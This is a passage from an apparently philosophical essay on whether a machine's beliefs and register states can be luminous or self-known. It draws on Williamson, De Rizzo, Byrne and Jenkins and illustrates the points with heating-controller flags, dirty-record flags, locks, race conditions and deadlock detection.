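Suppose a machine does believe that the room is cold. Whether it can always know that it believes this is a separate question from whether R's value is luminous, and the recent work on the first question concerns people.

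In one of Williamson's arguments against luminous knowledge, Mr Magoo looks at a distant tree. The tree is 666 inches tall, but Magoo can't judge its height to the inch from where he stands. He knows this, so he knows that if the tree were 2 inches tall, he wouldn't know that it wasn't 1 inch tall. He does know that it isn't 1 inch tall. If he also knows that he knows this, he can infer that it isn't 2 inches tall, and by the same reasoning that it isn't 3, and so on up to the false conclusion that it isn't 666. De Rizzo observes that the contradiction disappears if we replace "knows" with "believes" throughout, because Magoo then has a false belief that the tree isn't 666 inches tall.

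The cold-morning argument can also be made about belief. The woman's belief that she feels cold fades during the morning, so there should be a moment when she has the belief but is too close to losing it to know that she has it. De Rizzo replies that many theories of how people know their own beliefs imply a tight connection between having a belief and believing that one has it. In one version, a person becomes certain that she believes something when her confidence in it reaches a threshold, and just below that threshold she has no confidence at all that she believes it. His example is watching a distant figure approach until one suddenly recognises Timothy Williamson.

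An engineer could build a machine whose register N holds its confidence that the room is cold, to two decimal places, and whose program sets a flag B to 1 when N is at least 0.80 and to 0 otherwise. B changes from 0 to 1 as N goes from 0.79 to 0.80, so reliance on B jumps as confidence safety requires. If believing something is just having a stored confidence of at least 0.80, this machine's beliefs are as luminous as R. But if belief also depends on patterns of behaviour, or on what is outside the machine, B does not track it exactly.

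In another version, a person's confidence that she believes something exactly equals her confidence in the thing itself. De Rizzo supports this version with the closest published parallel to a readout. A thermometer stands in a slowly warming liquid, and a second device registers the thermometer's reading. He says that the device knows the reading at each moment, even though the reading changes a moment later, because it would have registered any other reading equally well. This is a good reason not to demand a margin for error from the device, but anyone who doubts that a machine can know its register state will also doubt that the device knows anything.

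De Rizzo's evidence that people are like this is weaker. He cites studies in which people classify something they see and then judge whether they got it right, and he takes the correlation between their accuracy at the two tasks as indirect support. But even a strong correlation leaves plenty of room for mistakes in borderline cases, and Williamson's argument needs only one such case.

De Rizzo also discusses an idea that suits machines rather well. Gareth Evans noticed that people usually find out whether they believe something by thinking about the thing itself. When Anna is asked whether she believes that her train leaves at nine, she thinks about trains rather than inspecting her mind. Alex Byrne turned this into a rule: if p, believe that you believe that p. The controller could follow it by setting a register S, which means "I believe that the room is cold", to 1 whenever W holds 1.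 If the sensor sticks at a low reading in a warm room, W is wrong about the room, but S is right because the controller does have that false belief. This kind of self-knowledge therefore survives a fault that destroys knowledge of the room. But it requires W's 1 to be a belief already, and the rule can't make it one.

Jenkins thinks that judging, which is an event, is a better candidate for luminosity than believing, which is a state. His reason is that an act counts as a judgment, rather than a supposition for the sake of argument, partly because the person takes herself to be judging. He thinks that someone who loses track of the fact that she is working out the quickest way home is no longer working it out. Copying a 1 into W is also an event, but the controller cannot merely suppose that the room is cold, so it cannot take itself to be judging rather than supposing. A planning program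 that marked some entries as assumptions and others as accepted facts, and treated them differently, would come closer.

### Locks and changed records

R has so far seemed like poor material for self-knowledge, because what it is useful for depends on the room. But programmers often use one-bit flags to record facts about the computer itself. McCarthy gives a practical example involving computers that many people share. If the system won't run someone's program, the person fixing it may ask whether the system believes that the user's quota is used up, and can often test this without knowing much about how the system works inside.

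Another common flag marks a record in memory as changed since the program last saved it to disk. When the flag is 0, the program skips the slow work of saving. As in the elder brother example, the absence of a 1 shows that the record is unchanged only if every routine that changes the record also sets the flag. If one routine doesn't, the program can read the flag accurately and still lose a user's changes.

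A lock is a flag that keeps two programs from changing the same record at once. A program that reads 0 sets the flag to 1, changes the record and sets the flag back to 0. If it reads 1, it waits. If reading the flag and setting it are separate steps, two programs can both read 0 before either sets the flag to 1, and both can then change the record at the same time.

| Step | Program A | Program B | Flag |
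|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | reads 0 | | 0 |
| 2 | | reads 0 | 0 |
| 3 | sets the flag | | 1 |
| 4 | | sets the flag | 1 |
| 5 | changes the record | changes the record | 1 |

Both readings were correct, and both were out of date by the time the programs acted on them. Processors therefore have a single instruction that reads a flag and sets it before any other program can change it. A program that gets a 0 from this instruction holds the lock until it releases it. So it can rely on holding the lock for as long as it needs to, provided that the other programs respect locks too.

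Moore's work on planning helps explain why this is valuable. He argues that someone can carry out a plan only if she knows which action it requires. To phone Smith, she has to know Smith's number, not just that she must dial it. To carry out "if P, do this, otherwise do that", she has to know whether P is true. A program can always follow "if the flag holds 1, wait", because it can always check the flag. It can follow "if anybody else is changing the record, wait" only by checking some such flag. A machine's instructions can safely depend only on conditions it can always check.

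The lock example seems to refute the part of the claim that says knowing such states is no use. It doesn't refute the part that says knowing them takes no skill, because reading a flag takes none, and the cleverness in the lock belongs to whoever designed the instruction. But one can object that the flag itself is useful, not anybody's knowledge of it. A bolt on a bathroom door also keeps two people from using the room at once, even though it has no knowledge.

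An example invented by Agolli gives the objection some support. An agent has reached 1,000 conclusions, and a reliable critic has warned against all of them. The warnings are right about 900 conclusions and wrong about 100. The agent also has an internal signal, which is present for 95 of the 100 good conclusions and only 45 of the 900 bad ones, but the part of the agent that judges its own reasoning cannot consult it. The agent gains a point for each good conclusion it keeps and loses a point for each bad one it keeps. It scores −800 if it keeps everything, 0 if it drops everything, and 95 − 45 = 50 if it keeps only the conclusions with the signal. The agent does best by using a state that its self-assessment cannot consult, so a program's good use of a flag doesn't show that it knows what the flag holds in any sense richer than the external one.

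Some uses of locks need more than a bolt provides. Suppose program A holds the lock on the customer list and is waiting for the lock on the orders, while program B holds the lock on the orders and is waiting for the customer list. Neither will ever finish. Many database systems record which locks each program holds and is waiting for, check whether the chain of waiting programs leads back to its start, and cancel one of the programs if it does. No single flag records that the two are stuck, so the system has to combine "A holds this lock" with other premises about itself, and the conclusion determines what it does next. For a system like that, knowing the state of a lock is both useful and a fair example of the reasoning that Agolli requires of a belief, whereas the heating controller's branch is useful only in the way a bolt is.
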